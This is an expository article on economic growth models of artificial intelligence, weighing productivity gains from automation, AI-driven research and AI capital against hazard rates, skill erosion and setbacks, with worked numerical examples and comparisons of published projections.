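# Artificial intelligence and long-run growth: productivity gains against accumulated risk in growth models

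## What do growth models mean by AI intensity, risk and stability?

A growth model is a small set of equations that describes how an economy's output changes over decades. Economists use such models to explain why income per person rises, what determines how fast it rises, and what could change that speed. In recent years, many have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the equations, either as a machine that does work people used to do or as an aid to research. Some also assume that using more AI raises output but increases the risk of a crisis, of losing skills that production depends on, or of human extinction. These economists disagree widely about how much AI is worth having, and a good part of the disagreement comes from what each means by "more AI" and "risk".

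### What a growth model contains

The core of a growth model is a production function, which gives output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, computers), labour L and a number A that stands for technology. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, starts from Y = AK^α L^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. If only capital grows, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A saving rule determines how capital changes over time. If people invest a fixed share s of output, and a fraction d of the capital stock wears out each year, capital grows by sY − dK a year. Technology improves either at a rate the economist assumes or because the economy puts resources into research. To judge which path is best, a model also needs a welfare measure, which turns a whole path of consumption into one number. An imagined social planner picks the path with the highest number.

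Suppose people in this economy double the share of income they save. Capital and output rise, but each extra machine adds less output and the growing stock of machines needs more replacement, so the extra growth eventually stops. With α at one third, output per person ends up about 41% higher than it would have been, then grows at its old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting change in the yearly growth rate, which in this simple model can come only from faster technical progress. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts that progress at roughly 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. By Jones's figures, American income per person has grown at 2.0% a year since the 1880s, with no speed-up from electricity, semiconductors or the internet.

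Forecasts that AI will "boost growth" can mean either effect. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a scenario of each sort. In one, based on a Goldman Sachs estimate, widespread adoption makes world output 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, and growth then returns to its trend of 2.07%. The gain is permanent, but it equals a little over three years of ordinary growth. In the other, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year by 2045 and stays there. At 2.07% an economy doubles in about 34 years, and at 18% in about four. (Trammell and Korinek also study cases in which the growth rate itself never stops rising.)

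### Four measures of AI use

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, measures AI use by how long the AI runs. While an advanced AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so running it for T years takes consumption from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Jones calls T the intensity of AI use, and his planner chooses it once. Although T is expressed in years, the model treats it as an amount of AI use, with all the growth and danger arriving immediately. Any survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

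Task-based models instead measure AI intensity as a share. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into a fixed range of tasks and write β for the share that capital performs. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a worker, so productivity, wages and the cost of capital determine β. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, splits AI intensity into the fraction of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, and how much productivity rises per task. As a rough illustration, if AI affects 40% of tasks, people use it for half of those, and productivity rises by 25% in each task where they use it, overall productivity rises by about 5%.

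Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, measure adoption by the share of sectors that have switched from an old technology to a new one. They assume that the new technology improves faster each year than the old one, so switching raises growth as well as the level of output. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, measures AI intensity by the amount of AI capital, meaning data centres that run trained models. Firms own these as they own other machines, but they do the work of labour. Each unit adds to the economy's effective workforce, up to a ceiling set by data, power and organisations' ability to absorb AI.

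These measures of AI intensity cannot be converted into one another. Years of running an AI can only accumulate, whereas a sector can sometimes switch back, and installed capital can remain after an investment boom ends. The models also link these measures to risk differently. In Jones's model, every extra year of AI makes disaster more probable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, the number of adopting sectors affects how much damage a disaster does, but not whether or when it happens. They assume this for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. A conclusion about "more AI" from one of these two models therefore may not hold in the other.

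### Setbacks, erosion and extinction

A recoverable setback destroys some output or capital but leaves an economy that can grow again. Caballero's failed investment boom is an example. If investors lose their optimism too early, the economy falls back to its earlier path, with much less AI capital. The disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits the description less well, because some sectors cannot return to the old technology when it strikes, and the damage in those sectors keeps growing along with the technology that causes it. Sectors that can switch back do so, people survive, and the rest of the economy continues to produce.

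Stability can mean that setbacks are rare, or that the economy returns to where it was after one. Whether it returns depends on how many steady states it has. In a steady state, investment just replaces the capital that wears out, so the economy stays where it is. If an economy has a single steady state and moves toward it from any starting point, it will eventually recover from every shock. Caballero's model has two steady states, one with low capital and one with high capital, so a large enough shock can move the economy permanently from one to the other. Instability in this sense need not be bad, since wages are higher in the high-capital state.

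Erosion works more slowly, and no single event marks it. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models the wearing down of unaided human skill. Each person hands a fraction a of their demanding mental work to AI, and their skill k changes from one period to the next according to

k(next) = (1 − d)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx.

Skill k fades at rate d. It grows through the work people still do themselves (the function ℓ) and through deliberate practice x, which has effectiveness ν. In normal times, output is k multiplied by a factor that rises with AI intensity a. Heavier use of AI therefore raises output today, but people do less of the work themselves, which lowers the skill that future output depends on.

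Some made-up numbers show how long this can stay hidden. Let skill start at 1, fade by 5% a year, and hold steady if people do all their own thinking. Now let them hand half of it to AI, with no extra practice, and let that raise output by 60% at any given level of skill. Output jumps from 1 to 1.6. Skill then drifts down towards 0.5 and output towards 0.8, but output stays above its starting point for about 27 years. Stability in this setting is the condition of the stock, which output figures alone do not reveal. (Meng's equation is an assumption about how skill behaves and not a measurement of it. Meng also makes the probability of a crisis rise as reliance on AI grows relative to skill, so that erosion can end in a setback.)

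Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of what *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes as "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". Recovery is impossible after such an event, so the number of steady states is irrelevant, and stability means that the probability of the event stays low every year.

### Hazard rates and survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard up over time gives cumulative risk, and the probability of getting through is

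S(t) = e^(−cumulative risk), or e^(−δt) when the hazard is constant.

A hazard of 1% a year for 40 years gives a cumulative risk of 0.4 and a survival probability of e^(−0.4), about 0.67, so the chance of disaster is about one in three. Over the same period, growth of 2% a year multiplies consumption by e^(0.8), about 2.2, and growth of 10% multiplies it by e⁴, about 55. (These figures use continuous compounding, as the models do. Compounding once a year at 10% gives a factor of 45.) The growth rates have some basis, since 2% is the historical American rate and 10% is Jones's deliberately generous guess about advanced AI, but the hazard has much less. Jones tries 1% and 2% and calls both values "completely made up". For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes of extinction carry a hazard below one in 870,000 a year, which makes a 1% hazard at least 8,700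 times as large.

Cumulative risk is not a probability, and the gap between the two widens as they grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pacts to restrain AI development, calculates cumulative risk from the probability of catastrophe, P, as −ln(1 − P). Its baseline for development at full speed is a cumulative risk of ln 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

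Over an unlimited horizon, how the hazard changes over time matters more than its starting value. A constant hazard of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, less than a 1% chance of surviving five centuries, and no chance of surviving for ever. If the hazard starts at 1% and then shrinks by 2% a year, cumulative risk (the hazard added up over time) never exceeds 0.5, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 61%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite.

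The hazard can fall because the world gets safer or, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because people learn that it was safer than they feared. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a new technology can cause a disaster, and that if it can, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year. The hazard they face starts at 2.5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, they should put the chance that the technology can cause one at about 27%, and the hazard at about 1.3% a year.

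### Discounting and the value of consumption

If extinction counts as zero consumption, multiplying the two results of the 40-year example gives expected consumption of about 37 times today's level. A planner who cared only about that average would choose 10% growth over a safe 2% without hesitation. Few people would. Growth models can represent their reluctance with a discount rate and a curved utility function.

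The discount rate, ρ, reduces the weight on well-being t years ahead to e^(−ρt). If N people each have constant well-being u forever, total welfare is Nu/ρ. A constant extinction hazard, δ, has the same effect as a higher discount rate and changes the total to Nu/(ρ + δ). With ρ at 2% a year, a permanent hazard of 1% a year therefore reduces total welfare by a third.

The utility function turns consumption c into well-being. The standard one is

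u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The risk aversion coefficient γ sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the benefit of one more unit falls to a half if γ is 1 (log utility), to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. Acemoglu and Lensman instead value every unit of output equally, so they must assume a discount rate higher than the new technology's growth rate, or welfare would be infinite.

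For γ above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. The denominator is also negative, so the whole term is subtracted from ū. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, which rises towards ū but never exceeds it, however rich people become. Log utility rises slowly but has no upper limit.

The constant ū has another job. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, and without ū every level of consumption would give negative utility when γ is above 1, so that death would be preferable to any life at all. He chooses ū to match evidence on what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implies that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. In the notation of these models this value is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. With today's consumption set to 1, the match requires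 ū to be 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Utility then takes these values:

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.2 (40 years at 2%) | 6.80 | 6.55 | 6.40 |
| 55 (40 years at 10%) | 10.00 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ at 2, ordinary growth already delivers more than half of all the extra well-being that consumption could ever bring. Jones's results on how long to run a dangerous AI depend heavily on this upper limit on well-being from consumption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models that weigh AI's growth against its risks "indispensable" but objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good in an economy run by machines.

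The utility function also shows why the kind of risk in a model matters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when a catastrophe only cuts consumption by some percentage, people would give up the same share of income to avoid it however rich they are. With γ = 2, people at today's level would permanently give up about 0.25% of their consumption to remove a 1% chance of a permanent 20% fall in consumption, and so would people twice as rich. To remove a one-off 1% chance of extinction, people at today's level would give up about 5.7%, and people twice as rich about 11.5%, because richer people have more to lose and miss the money less.

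## How could more AI raise the long-run growth rate?

The survival examples assumed growth of 10% a year without explaining where it would come from. In growth models, AI can raise output in three ways. It can take over tasks that people do now, help produce new ideas, or become a form of capital that replaces labour and that an economy can build as fast as it saves. Depending on the model's assumptions, each may raise only the level of output, raise the growth rate permanently, or make growth accelerate without limit.

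### Automating tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in a paper also called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe output as a combination of many tasks, each of which either machines or people perform:

Y = (∫ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here yᵢ is the amount of task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. A factory with unlimited design software still needs someone to assemble the product, so beyond some point better software adds almost nothing. Economists call the scarce tasks bottlenecks or weak links. The idea goes back to William Baumol, who argued that growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

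Jones and Tonetti work out how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. They assume that cognitive work makes up a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their main estimate, making all of that work infinitely productive raises GDP by less than a fifth. The gain is 50% with σ at 0.5, 238% at 0.75, and infinite at 1. The formula leaves the other tasks unchanged, so output would rise further if displaced workers moved into them. History gives some support to a low σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet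 American growth has stayed near 2%.

All of these gains raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because the set of automated tasks is fixed. Sustained growth requires continued automation. If machines are plentiful and already do a share β of tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and effective labour is proportional to (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)). Suppose machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones shows that output per person then grows at θ/(1−σ) a year. With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% growth, and doubling growth to 4% requires automating 2.8%. Automation at its old pace therefore only maintains the existing growth rate, which may be all that electricity and computers did. AI raises the growth rate if it makes automation faster. The formula is exact only once machines do nearly all tasks,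 and Jones doubts that it describes today's economy.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and when they were automated, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. That minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply.

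Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If 5% of tasks always need people, unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6 (with σ at 0.3). Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth may or may not explode. In their simulation of automation at its historical pace, these three cases look the same for about 75 years, so growth figures from the next few decades could not show which one is occurring.

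### AI that produces ideas

The second route runs through research. A standard equation for the growth rate of technology, g_A, is

g_A = c · R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research proceeds in parallel. It is usually below 1, since ten teams do not make ten times the discoveries of one. The exponent β (not the automated share this time) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For g_A to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, which gives

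g_A = (λ/β) × the growth rate of research effort.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of one third for λ/β, which means that technology grows by 1% a year when research effort grows by 3%, and by 3% when research effort grows by 9%. A single doubling of research effort speeds up technology growth only temporarily, eventually leaving technology 26% higher than it would have been but growing at its old rate. Adding a fixed number of AI researchers, however large, therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. The long-run rate rises if the number of AI researchers keeps growing faster than the human research workforce did.

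That number could grow very fast for some time. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. But because the economy has to pay for it, it cannot grow faster than output in the very long run.

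A feedback loop appears once machines do all the research. Research effort then depends on capital, capital grows with output, and output grows with technology, so technology helps to pay for its own improvement. If goods production still needs people, the equation becomes

g_A = c · L^λ · A^(λ−β),

where L is the labour force. When β is larger than λ, ideas get harder to find faster than the feedback can compensate, and growth settles at λ/(β−λ) times the growth rate of the labour force. With λ/β at one third and a labour force growing by 1% a year, automating all research raises technology growth from 0.33% to just 0.5%. When λ is larger than β, each advance brings the next one sooner and growth accelerates without limit.

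Suppose, for illustration, that the growth rate starts at 4% and rises without limit in proportion to output. Output first doubles after 12.5 years, then after another 6.25, then after about three more, and becomes infinite after 25 years in total. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that infinite output is physically impossible. A result like this is best read as a strong acceleration that continues until something outside the model stops it.

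Estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1. The estimate of one third is for the whole American economy. It rises to about three fifths assuming that human research has slowed partly because the average researcher has become less able, a problem AI avoids because developers can copy the best model. For semiconductors alone the ratio is about 5, and for AI software it appears to exceed 1. The loop could therefore produce runaway progress in chips and software while staying weak elsewhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) connect the sectors, so that progress in one helps the others and higher output finances more research everywhere. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of other research leads to explosive growth within six years.

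However, some research cannot be sped up. If experiments must be done one after another, growth approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. Trammell and Korinek add that progress may depend on data that only ordinary economic activity generates. Faster invention can also discourage inventors, because each new product earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Trammell and Korinek describe a version of the Aghion, Jones and Jones model in which automating part of research lowers growth for this reason.

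AI already does some research work. Trammell and Korinek cite the system that predicts how proteins fold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and evidence that AI contributes to firms' growth mainly by speeding up product innovation. In both cases AI speeds up part of the work, whereas the explosive growth results above assume that machines do all of it, at least in software.

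### Capital that replaces labour

The third route needs no new ideas at all. An economy can save and build more machines, but it cannot build more workers, so labour becomes scarce and extra machines add less and less. How fast their value falls depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use ε% more capital per worker. A common production function with this property is

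Y = (a(AK)^ρ + (1−a)(BL)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε−1)/ε.

A and B measure the productivity of capital and of labour, and a is the weight on capital. Hold technology and labour fixed and let capital grow:

- If ε is below 1, output approaches a ceiling that the supply of labour sets.
- If ε equals 1, as in the simple model Y = AK^α L^(1−α), output has no ceiling, but the return on extra capital falls towards zero and growth eventually stops.
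- If ε is above 1, output per unit of capital falls only as far as a floor, q = a^(1/ρ)A.

If output per unit of capital cannot fall below a floor q, growth can continue for ever. The growth rate tends towards sq − d, where s is again the share of output saved and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Accumulation alone therefore sustains growth if the elasticity ε is above 1 and sq is larger than d. If s is 20% and d is 5%, a floor of 0.25 gives no lasting growth, a floor of 0.5 gives 5% a year, and a floor of 1 gives 15%. Machines do not have to be perfect substitutes for people, as Growiec and Prettner note, though an elasticity only slightly above 1 may not be enough.

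Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at 1 or less, so AI would have to change how production works before this route opened. An AI that could do every task would make that change. They argue that it need not be cheap, because rising wages will eventually make any machine that can do all human work worth buying. The growth rate is then permanently higher, and if the machines also keep improving, q rises and growth keeps accelerating. Part of the effect can arrive before AI can do every task. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people and capital has a weight of one third in making them. If capital grows by 15% a year, consumption grows by 5%.

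Growiec and Prettner expect output in a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as computing power, historically 20–30% a year, assuming that energy, cooling and chip production do not limit growth. The usual objection is that land and natural resources cannot accumulate. Trammell and Korinek respond with a model in which a fixed resource always earns 5% of income. Long-run growth is then 20 times (1/0.05) the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times when labour does not accumulate and capital earns a third of income. With technology improving by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. If nothing could replace the resource, it would eventually stop growth, but they think that point is far away, because people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the earth as sunlight. This answers the objection well for the eventual limit, but much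 less well for the next twenty years, when growth would depend on how quickly people can build power stations, grids and chip factories.

### Why projections differ

The best-known low projection is Daron Acemoglu's, from 2024. He combined the share of tasks that AI would affect with the cost saving on each, and estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he judged most of the tasks within AI's reach to be of low value or beyond what it could yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel disputed his inputs in 2024 and, by Jones and Tonetti's account, calculated 0.7 points a year, ten times as much. AI can now do many tasks that Acemoglu left out, so his number is mainly of historical interest. His method was also never meant for the long run,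 since it measures a level gain spread over a decade and leaves out any speed-up in research.

Near the other extreme is *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI. Its production function is

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ,

where T combines all labour tasks, K is ordinary capital and F is a fixed resource such as land. Investment in chips and algorithms creates "digital workers" who do a growing share of the tasks in T. Technology outside AI, A, stays constant, so the extra growth comes from accumulating digital labour and the capital that goes with it. A planner who foresees everything chooses how much to invest. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI is able to do just 30% of tasks.

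Such a high figure is surprising in a model with weak links. It is partly explained by GATE's default σ of about 0.61, twice Jones and Tonetti's. By the effective-labour formula, automating 30% of tasks can multiply the labour input by at most 2.5 at GATE's value and 1.7 at theirs. Some of GATE's early growth is thus a large level gain that occurs within a few years. Investment explains the rest. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate project over several years. Potlogea and Ho call the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they add investor uncertainty, weaker incentives for research and workers who cannot change tasks, growth is still 12% by the time AI can do 40% of tasks. The model leaves out adoption delays and the need for robots, so its dates are less reliable than its account of where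 growth could come from.

Other projections fall between Acemoglu's and GATE's, or close to GATE's. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) collects several, including a much-cited scenario by Korinek and Suh. RAND, an American research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it fully and safely replaces them.

| Projection | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
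| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Machines improve as they have across American business |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 3.5% a year by 2050 | By 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks |
| RAND | 3.8 points a year more than with assistive AI, on average | AI replaces workers safely |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Almost 10% a year by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers |
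| Korinek and Suh | About 18% a year | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Growiec and Prettner | 20–30% a year | Output keeps pace with computing power |

Jones and Tonetti's two cases come from one model and differ mainly in how fast machines improve. The fast case starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. In a newer run, presented in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in that case reaches 13%. The strength of all the feedback in the model is summarized by one number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. Even the slow case has a Φ of 0.95, which with population growth of 1% implies growth of 19% a year in the very distant future. A Φ of 0.9 would imply 9%, and 0.8 would imply 4%. Small errors in measuring past automation therefore lead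 to large differences in implied long-run growth. In the fast case Φ is 2.06, but weak links still delay the explosion by about 40 years.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the split in opinion largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. This is consistent with the survey by Karger and colleagues, which asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts disagreed mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive, so news of a more capable model will do little to resolve their disagreement.

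Part of that disagreement is about how quickly firms reorganise. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and that productivity can even fall while firms rebuild their processes around a new technology. In most of these models, such delays would postpone faster growth without changing the eventual rate. *AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) gives a reason why they might affect the rate permanently. In its model, AI does nothing for a firm until the firm's spending on data, legal compliance and reorganisation passes a threshold. If the threshold is 10% of output and each point above it raises productivity by 2%, a firm that spends 15% gains 10%, and one that spends 8% gains nothing. Workers train for AI only if they expect firms to invest, and firms invest only if enough workers have trained. Two economies with the same technology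 can therefore grow at different rates indefinitely if people in one of them expect no gains from AI.

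## Can instability cancel the growth that AI brings?

All three routes to faster growth assume that nothing interrupts the economy. If AI also causes crises, each one undoes some of the earlier growth. How much growth remains depends on how often crises happen and, above all, on how much of each loss is permanent.

### Growth minus setbacks

Suppose output grows at a trend rate g, and setbacks arrive at random with hazard λ per year. Each one permanently destroys a share b of output, after which growth resumes at the trend rate from the lower level. If N setbacks happen in T years, output goes from Y₀ to

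Y_T = Y₀ · e^(gT) · (1−b)^N.

Taking logarithms and dividing by T gives the yearly growth rate over the whole period, g + (N/T)·ln(1−b). Over a long enough period the number of setbacks per year, N/T, settles at λ. Since ln(1−b) is negative, the long-run growth rate is

g − λ·|ln(1−b)|.

For a loss of 30%, |ln(1−b)| is about 0.357, so one such setback every 50 years on average (λ = 2%) lowers long-run annual growth by 0.71 percentage points. The figure exceeds 0.30 because an economy that loses 30% of its output has to grow by 43% to recover.

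Average output across many economies with the same g, λ and b grows at g − λb, which is always faster than the long-run rate. With trend growth of 6%, a hazard of 20% and a loss of 30%, average output stays constant, because 6% minus 20% × 30% is zero. But a typical century contains 20 setbacks, which leave output at 32% of its starting level. Only about 22% of these economies end the century richer than they began, and a few become rich enough to keep the average constant. Each country has only one history, so the long-run rate is a better guide to its likely future. A planner with log utility would also rank growth paths by the long-run rate.

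Only permanent losses have a growth effect. If output always returns to its old trend line after a setback, long-run growth is still g, and setbacks have only a level effect. The economy is often below the line, but the gap does not keep widening, so it has almost no effect on the yearly growth rate over a long period. Suppose the economy in the last example closes 20% of the remaining gap each year. Its output is then typically about 30% below trend, but it grows by 6% a year, and after about seven years it has typically overtaken an economy that grows steadily at 2%.

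### An illustrative economy

The following numbers are made up, to show how the trade-off works. Let AI intensity a run from 0 (no AI) to 1 (AI wherever it can be used). Trend growth is 2% + 4%·a, so full use of AI triples it. The hazard is 0.20·a², and each setback permanently destroys 30% of output. Long-run growth is then

2% + 4%·a − 7.1%·a².

| AI intensity | Trend growth | Average time between setbacks | Growth lost to setbacks | Long-run growth |
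|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | no setbacks | 0 | 2.00% |
| 0.28 | 3.12% | 64 years | 0.56 points | 2.56% |
| 0.56 | 4.24% | 16 years | 2.24 points | 2.00% |
| 0.75 | 5.00% | 9 years | 4.01 points | 0.99% |
| 1 | 6.00% | 5 years | 7.13 points | −1.13% |

Growth peaks at about 2.6% a year when AI intensity is about 0.28. At 0.56 the whole gain from AI is gone, and with full use of AI the economy shrinks by about 1.1% a year. People living in an economy at 0.56 could easily misjudge it, because the chance of a decade without a setback is better than even, and output would grow by more than 4% a year during that decade.

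Growth peaks at an intermediate level of AI use because the hazard depends on the square of a, so the first uses of AI add almost no risk. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to a, every unit of AI adds the same growth and the same risk, and the best choice is either full use or none. With a hazard of 0.20·a, even the first unit reduces growth by more than it adds. With a hazard of 0.10·a, full use is best and gives growth of 2.4%. The best choice switches from full use to none when the coefficient rises above about 0.11. Two economists who agree on the growth and risk at full use could therefore disagree about whether to use any AI, because they assume different hazard curves between zero and one.

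The hazard could also depend on past use of AI, as it would if AI slowly wore down people's skills. One way to model this is to set the hazard to 0.20·X², where X is a stock that starts at zero and moves 5% of the way toward a each year. An economy that goes straight to full use has an 89% chance of no setback in its first ten years, and it grows by 6% a year until one occurs. X eventually catches up with a, so long-run growth is still −1.1%. But allowing for the average loss from setbacks, growth stays above 2% for about 28 years, and typical output stays above that of an economy without AI for about 65 years. If the economy gave up AI at that point, the risk would fade only gradually, because X takes 14 years to halve. If the effect of past use never faded, the hazard would keep rising, and any constant use of AI would eventually make the economy shrink.

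The formula can also be used to calculate how often setbacks would have to occur to cancel a forecast rise in growth. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, growth reaches 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above its historical rate. One extra permanent loss of 30% every 71 years would cancel that gain. Cancelling a rise from 2% to 10% would take such a loss every four and a half years. Rare crises can therefore easily cancel a modest rise in growth, but cancelling a very large one would take more instability than any rich country has experienced in modern times.

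### What past disasters cost

Economists have mostly studied rare disasters to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Investors who fear an occasional economic collapse demand a high return for holding shares. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, estimated from the history of 35 countries that the chance of output falling by 15% or more was just under 2% a year. Pindyck and Wang (2009), in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*, cite a later count by Barro and José Ursúa, who found that the chance of a fall of 10% or more was 3.8% a year and that the average size of these falls was 20–22%.

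If all those losses were permanent, the formula implies they lowered long-run growth by about 0.9 points a year. But *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, which uses consumption data for 24 countries over more than 100 years, finds that countries later recovered roughly half of what they had lost, which reduces the estimate to about 0.4 points. Historical growth of 2% already includes such losses, so only the additional setbacks that AI causes count against its benefits. If AI tripled the historical frequency of disasters, it would lower growth by 0.8 to 1.8 points. That is more than the entire gain in Jones and Tonetti's slow case but a small part of a rise in growth to 10%.

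Recovery also makes a large difference in the illustrative economy. If half of each 30% loss is later made up, the permanent loss is 15%. Growth then peaks at 3.2%, at an AI intensity of about 0.62, and is still 2.7% with full use of AI. Recovering half of the losses therefore preserves part of the gain from AI, which the same crises, at the same frequency, would wipe out if the economy recovered none.

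It is uncertain whether AI-related setbacks would follow the historical pattern. Many of the disasters in the historical data belong to the two World Wars or the Great Depression, and Pindyck and Wang point out that the catastrophes of most interest today have little or no precedent. They therefore work backwards from American financial and economic data for 1947–2008, asking what shocks investors must have expected. In their model, output is proportional to capital (including skills and know-how), and random shocks permanently destroy part of it. The average growth rate is

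φ(i) − λ·E(1−Z),

where φ(i) is the growth that investment produces without shocks, Z is the share of capital that survives a shock, and E(1−Z) is the average loss. This is the average-growth version of the formula, with losses of varying size.

In Pindyck and Wang's main estimate, a shock arrives every 1.4 years and destroys about 4% of capital. The economy would grow by 5% a year without shocks and grows by 2% with them. Most of the difference comes from small losses that resemble ordinary wear and tear. Losses of 15% or more account for only about 0.3 percentage points. A loss that large has a 1.7% chance of happening in any year, or 57% over 50 years. People would accept a permanent consumption tax of up to about 7% if it limited every loss to 15%, though recoveries would lower the acceptable tax. Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, estimates that society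 would give up about 20% of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, and much less to eliminate ordinary fluctuations.

These inferred risks depend heavily on the method. In a 2011 draft of Pindyck and Wang's paper, shocks were much rarer, at 1.5% a year, but destroyed 30% of capital on average. The chance of losing at least a quarter of all capital in a given year was about 0.8% in the draft and 0.09% in the 2012 revision. Both versions use American data for the same period, but the draft takes the size of ordinary fluctuations as given and matches, among other things, the extra return on shares, while the revision infers the shocks from the variability of share returns. Since estimates for the same economy can differ this much, estimates of the hazard from a technology with a much shorter record should have wide margins of error.

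### Saving more because the future is risky

So far, the trend rate has not depended on the risk. But people who fear a disaster may save more, and in many growth models more saving means faster growth. Economists call this precautionary saving. Gomes (2024), in *Economic Growth in the Age of Ubiquitous Threats*, presents a model by Thomas Douenne that separates this effect from the damage. Output is A times capital, people discount the future at rate ρ, and disasters with hazard λ destroy a share b of capital. Average growth is

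ψ(A − ρ) + (1 − ψ)·λ·D − λ·b, where D = ((1−b)^(1−γ) − 1)/(γ − 1).

The first term is growth without risk, the second is the effect of risk on saving, and the third is the average loss from disasters. D measures how much people dread a disaster, and it rises with their risk aversion γ. The new parameter ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, measures how readily people postpone consumption when the return on saving rises. Disaster risk lowers that return, but it also makes the future poorer. If ψ is below 1, the prospect of a poorer future outweighs the lower return and people save more. If ψ is above 1, they consume more now because their capital may not survive.

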